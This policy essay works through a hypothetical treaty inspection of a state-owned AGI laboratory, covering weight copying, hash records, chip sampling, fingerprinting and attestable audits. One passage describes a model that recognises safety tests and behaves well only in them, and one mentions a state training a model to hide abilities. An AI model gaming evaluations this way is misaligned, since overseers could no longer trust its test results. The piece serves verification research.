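On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, a far more modest measure than inspections. He left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

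Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announced terms included no inspections. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

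On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A safety inspectorate would do similar pre-release assessments, although discussing methods is a much smaller step than letting foreigners apply them. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said the dialogue had already launched. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as due. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

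The MIRI team includes AI hotlines among the steps that governments could take now to prepare for a treaty. But if something went wrong at a state-owned laboratory, the other country would receive a warning through the hotline only if the government that owns the laboratory decided to send one.

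## A worked inspection of a state-owned AGI laboratory

This case is hypothetical, and the analysis is the author's own except where a source is named. A government that owns an AGI laboratory with 100,000 declared AI chips has joined a treaty that requires large models to pass agreed safety tests before anyone uses them, even inside the laboratory. Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests such a rule. A rival government suspects that the laboratory has trained a model with a trillion weights and used it without running the tests. It requests a challenge inspection, which under the treaty follows the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable.

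### Five days' warning

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Many data centres have outside links that carry 100 gigabits a second.

copying time = 16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then keep them out of the buildings for 108 hours after they land, long enough to copy the model 2,430 times.

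| Time since notice | Stage of the inspection | What the laboratory could have done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | The inspectors have not arrived | Sent a copy of the weights elsewhere |
| 24 hours | The state starts recording vehicles that leave | Erased the original and edited ordinary logs |
| 48 hours | The inspectors reach the perimeter | Taken drives out by car |
| 120 hours | The inspectors enter | Put every chip on permitted work and rehearsed the staff |
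| 204 hours | The inspection ends | |

Shorter notice would not solve this, because even the two hours' notice that the IAEA can give at a nuclear site is enough time to make 45 copies. A laboratory with no outside link could use a portable drive, and the chemical treaty does not let inspectors search staff as they leave. Inspectors also could not easily insist on unplugging the network, because the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* forbids exit monitoring that unreasonably hampers a site's normal operation.

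Erasing the evidence takes longer than copying it, but five days is enough. Cankaya estimates that overwriting the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, and overwriting its drives takes hours. When the inspectors arrived, they would find 100,000 chips doing permitted work, just as they would at a compliant laboratory.

### Records made before the request

The inspectors therefore need evidence that was out of the laboratory's control before anyone accused it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that each chip's built-in software should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory and compute a hash of the snapshot. The timing has to be random, or the laboratory could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. The laboratory keeps the snapshot, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the inspectors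 trust.

After a request, the inspectors pick some hashes. The laboratory must produce the matching snapshots and a history of the training behind them, including the data and settings. Repeating part of that training then shows whether the history is genuine.

The hashes themselves would reveal very little. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, 100,000 chips would produce 10,000 hashes a day, or 320 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. Even if every hash were secretly a piece of the model, smuggling out 2 terabytes this way would take about 17,000 years.

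In Cankaya's draft, the hashes come from network recorders instead, as in the design for fingerprinting a cluster's traffic. When the inspectors challenge a hash, the laboratory brings the matching data to a sealed room on its own premises, so nothing confidential leaves the site, even encrypted. If the data are missing or do not match, the laboratory fails the challenge. The five days are therefore much less useful to a laboratory that is cheating, because wiping the drives would itself produce a violation.

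Neither system exists yet. Shavit's system requires security features that many chips already in use lack, and a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat them. Recorders at the edge of a group of chips would miss training that stayed inside the group. For the rest of this case, suppose the treaty had required both systems and they worked.

### How many chips to examine

The inspectors cannot open 100,000 chips in three and a half days, so they take a random sample. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, give the formula that IAEA inspectors have used since the early 1990s, when they needed something they could work out on a hand-held calculator:

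*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

Here *n* is the sample size, *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number of items involved in the violation, and *β* is the accepted chance that the sample misses all *d* of them. In nuclear inspections, *d* is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. The IAEA accepts a higher *β* for states it finds more credible and for less sensitive plants.

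Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips took part in the secret training, and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing them all:

*n* = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 299

The formula is approximate, and the exact answer here is 298. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the two never differ by more than three items in cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

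The number of chips inspectors must sample depends heavily on how many were used in the violation. If 10,000 chips were used, a sample of 30 would be enough, but if only 100 were, the inspectors would need 2,951. Shavit projected that efficiently training a trillion-weight model would take a single H100 chip about 1.47 million days. A thousand such chips would need four years, so a laboratory that wanted to finish sooner would use many more, making the violation easier to detect. Adjusting a finished model can take far fewer chips, and those adjustments may be what makes it dangerous.

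To examine a chip, an inspector checks its serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for tampering. Shavit guesses that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if the host brought them to a central place. That is about four per working day, so examining 299 chips in 84 hours would take about 21 inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a narrower job that the host might prefer, in which inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks only to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitors.

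### When the work can move

The formula assumes that the evidence stays in one place while inspectors look for it, as a uranium container does, but a computing job may move during the search. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) describes systems that move a running job to other machines within tens of seconds, and newer ones that interrupt the job for less than a second. *CRIUgpu* (2025) presents a way to save and restore jobs spread across several chips without changing the program.

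Of the 299 chips in the sample, about three would belong to the secret run. If the operators saw the list before the inspectors reached those three, they could move the work to chips that were not on it. The chance of detection would fall from 95 per cent to zero, and a somewhat larger sample would not help. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to read all the chips at the same moment. Even that would fail if the operators paused the job before the inspectors landed. It would be better to sample the stored hashes, which show what each chip was doing last month.

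False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the inspectors' test always detects a violating chip but wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant ones. In a sample of 299 chips, an honest laboratory would produce about three alarms on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The guilty laboratory would produce about six. If the inspectors treated seven or more alarms as proof of a violation, they would wrongly accuse an honest laboratory about 3 per cent of the time but catch the guilty one less than 40 per cent of the time.

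An alarm should lead to a second, different check, such as repeating the recorded work, because running the same test again might repeat the same mistake. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, since inspectors cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether cheating or a software bug caused it.

### Managed access inside the laboratory

Inside the perimeter, the two sides would negotiate over each part of the laboratory. A workable bargain might look like this:

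| Part of the laboratory | What the inspectors would ask for | How the state could protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Machine halls | Their own choice of racks, and a check of serial numbers and cables | Escorts, covers over hardware designs, no cameras |
| Logs | The data behind hashes made before the request | Computers in a sealed room on site report only a match or a mismatch |
| Code | The programs behind the sampled jobs | Agreed software reads the code and reports only whether it fits the declaration |
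| Staff | Private interviews with the people who ran or approved the tests | A list of topics that excludes training methods |
| Weights | A fingerprint and a supervised test session | No copy leaves, and no inspector opens the file |

The chemical treaty lets the host log off its computers before inspectors enter. This protection is sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but it would have to be dropped for an AGI laboratory, where the computers are what they need to inspect.

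The interviews could be less dangerous than security officers fear. The accusation is mainly about dates, and answering "When did your team start using this model?" reveals nothing about how the model works. But the state employs everyone the inspectors would meet, and a researcher who contradicted the official account might reasonably fear losing a security clearance, even if the treaty promised privacy.

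The closest real comparison is a 2026 study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a private company. METR, which evaluates AI models, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This staff time comes to nearly 140 working days, compared with about 35 for ten inspectors in 84 hours. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

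Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version to avoid helping competitors. METR had still seen this evidence, and had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. An AI treaty could usefully give inspectors the same right.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Outsiders can evidently examine an unreleased model without taking it away. But any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and METR, which needed to stay on good terms with them, admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. An inspectorate that hoped for a second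 visit would feel the same pressure to stay on good terms with the laboratory.

### What a highly secure site could tolerate

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that could protect finished models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. Data would pass between some parts through one-way links, the software would not change, and few people could enter. RAND thinks governments could build the buildings now with proven technology.

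Some of these features would help an inspectorate. Because the software is fixed, a model's fingerprint should stay valid between visits, and a one-way link could carry hashes out without giving the inspectors a way in. The obvious obstacle is restricted entry, since a surprise visit to a running hall would go against the purpose of the building. The site could probably accept inspectors during construction, when they could examine the cabling and install recorders before any secrets arrived. Afterwards, it might let them check equipment at the edge of the secure area and enter a hall only when its chips were switched off.

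Training is harder to fit into this design because researchers constantly change their software. The state would probably run its models in a quiet, sealed building and develop them in a much busier one, which inspectors would have the most reason to visit.

Scher and Thiergart think a data centre's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to stop anyone removing chips if both sides could monitor them. Cankaya also proposes keeping a continuous record of who enters and which devices they touch, and suggests the host could insist on inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another.

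### Is the tested model the one in use?

Suppose the laboratory produces a certificate showing that a model passed the agreed tests. The inspectors need to know whether that model is the one its staff use. They could find out as follows:

1. When the model takes the tests, the laboratory computes a hash of its weights and lodges this fingerprint with the inspectorate, together with the date.
2. During the visit, the laboratory loads the model it says is in use onto test computers on site, and the inspectors compare the fingerprints.
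3. The inspectors choose some recorded answers that the laboratory's model gave before the request.
4. The test computers put the same prompts to the fingerprinted model and check that it gives the same answers.
5. The inspectors compare the date of the tests with the date of the first recorded answer.

The inspectors need the old answers because the laboratory could show visitors the tested file and use another for its work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) similarly explains that matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records, but someone must repeat the calculation to show that it was the one claimed.

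The fingerprint is easy to compute. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on ordinary processors. At that rate 2 terabytes would take an hour or two, and they expect AI chips to be much faster. But the fingerprint is a hash, which changes completely if a single weight changes, so a laboratory that adjusted its model every week would need a new one every week. The laboratory could also leave the weights alone and load an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how the model behaves. The fingerprint would therefore have to cover everything the laboratory loads with the model, including the model's standing instructions and the software that lets it act.

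Reproducing old answers is harder because identical models can give slightly different results on different hardware. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) works out how much variation is innocent, so that an inspector can recognise variation that is suspicious. Its tests used models with 3 to 30 billion weights, and the model in this case is more than thirty times larger than the largest of them.

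The inspectors might want to rerun the safety tests themselves. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) built a system in which the developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to a sealed part of a processor. The sealed part runs the tests without revealing the questions to the developer or the model's weights to the auditor, then publishes a signed result tied to hashes of the model and the tests.

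The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed model with 8 billion weights and produced about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a knowledge test and the uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent, so an inspector would have been testing a slightly different model. Schnabl and colleagues expect sealed AI chips to bring the extra cost down to about five times, but the versions they considered could not spread a model over several chips, which a 2-terabyte model would require.

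The two governments would also have to trust the company that made the sealed processor. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind such hardware are acceptable. Cankaya would instead use three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the first government, one by the second and one by a third party, and release a result only when all three groups agreed. That seems the better choice for rival governments, though nobody has built it yet.

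### What the inspectors still would not know

A perfect match would show that the laboratory used a tested model for the sampled work, but not that it had no other model. Sampling covers only declared chips, so inspectors would miss a second model trained at a hidden site unless it left traces in the recorded traffic. Foreign intelligence services would be more likely than inspectors to find that site.

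The model might also recognise the tests. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, thought this could weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment. A model that behaves dangerously in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, would fail only 0.5 per cent of the tests. If the permitted failure rate were 1 per cent, the model would be certified, and it would also pass every fingerprint check.

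Replaying real tasks from the laboratory's records would make the tests harder for the model to spot. But those records may contain classified work, so the state would want computers to judge the answers without letting the inspectors read them. The inspectors would then depend on an automated judge they could not easily check. A state that wanted its model to pass could also train it to recognise inspections or to hide an ability.

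### If the state cooperates

The best outcome for the inspectors would be a plain discrepancy in the dates. If the model's first recorded answer is from 3 March and the safety tests took place on 20 March, the laboratory broke the rule, and the inspectors can show it without learning anything about how the model works. If the dates are in order and the samples match, they can report that they found no violation in the records and chips they examined, but this does not show that the laboratory is safe.

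Under the chemical treaty's rules, the state would see a draft of the report within 20 days and could ask for unrelated secrets to be removed. The inspectorate would decide the final wording. The Executive Council would then need a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 of 41, to decide whether the state had violated the treaty. Fourteen members could therefore prevent a finding by abstaining, even though stopping the inspection would have taken 31 votes.

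Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the full conference of members can suspend some of a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it and refer a grave case to the United Nations. However, only the government that owns the laboratory can switch off the model.

### If the state invokes a national security exclusion

The state might instead admit the inspectors but declare on arrival that one building, with 20,000 chips, is off limits because it does defence work. Nobody on site could overrule it. The inspectors could still sample 299 of the other 80,000 chips, and would have about a 98 per cent chance of catching a secret run on 1,000 of those. But the state could put its secret run in the closed building, where the inspectors would have no chance of finding it. By Shavit's projection, 20,000 H100s could train the whole trillion-weight model in about 74 days.

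The inspectors should ask the state for fingerprints and test dates for the models in the closed building, instead of asking to enter it. These would reveal that the models existed but nothing about their design. If the state refused even this smaller request, its security argument would look much weaker.

The outcome depends on how negotiators wrote the exclusion. If they copied the American Additional Protocol, the state would be within its rights, and the inspectors could only record which chips they had not seen. If they also copied the IAEA's rule on being "not able to verify", the Council could act because those chips were unverified, without proving a violation. The accuser could release more of its intelligence to persuade other members, at some risk to its sources.

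### If the state refuses

If a government turned the team back at the airport, the inspectorate would not use force. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that other members could presume the government was hiding a worse one. Shavit compares refusing an inspection to refusing a financial audit.

The presumption is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because an innocent government may also refuse to let foreigners near its most valuable secrets. Suppose, using invented figures, that other governments initially see a 30 per cent chance that the laboratory is cheating, and that a cheat would refuse 60 per cent of the time and an innocent state 30 per cent of the time. A refusal should then raise their estimate only to 46 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.39). A refusal by a state with a long habit of secrecy would raise it even less.

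The Council could declare a breach, and the conference could suspend the state's rights. Individual governments would decide whether to go further by withholding chips, ceasing to share information about their own laboratories or dropping their own limits.

The inspectorate would keep the hashes it already held, and the refusing state could not change them. The state could stop sending new ones, but every other member would know the date it stopped. If the state later let the inspectors back in, they could start by asking for the data behind the last hashes it had sent.
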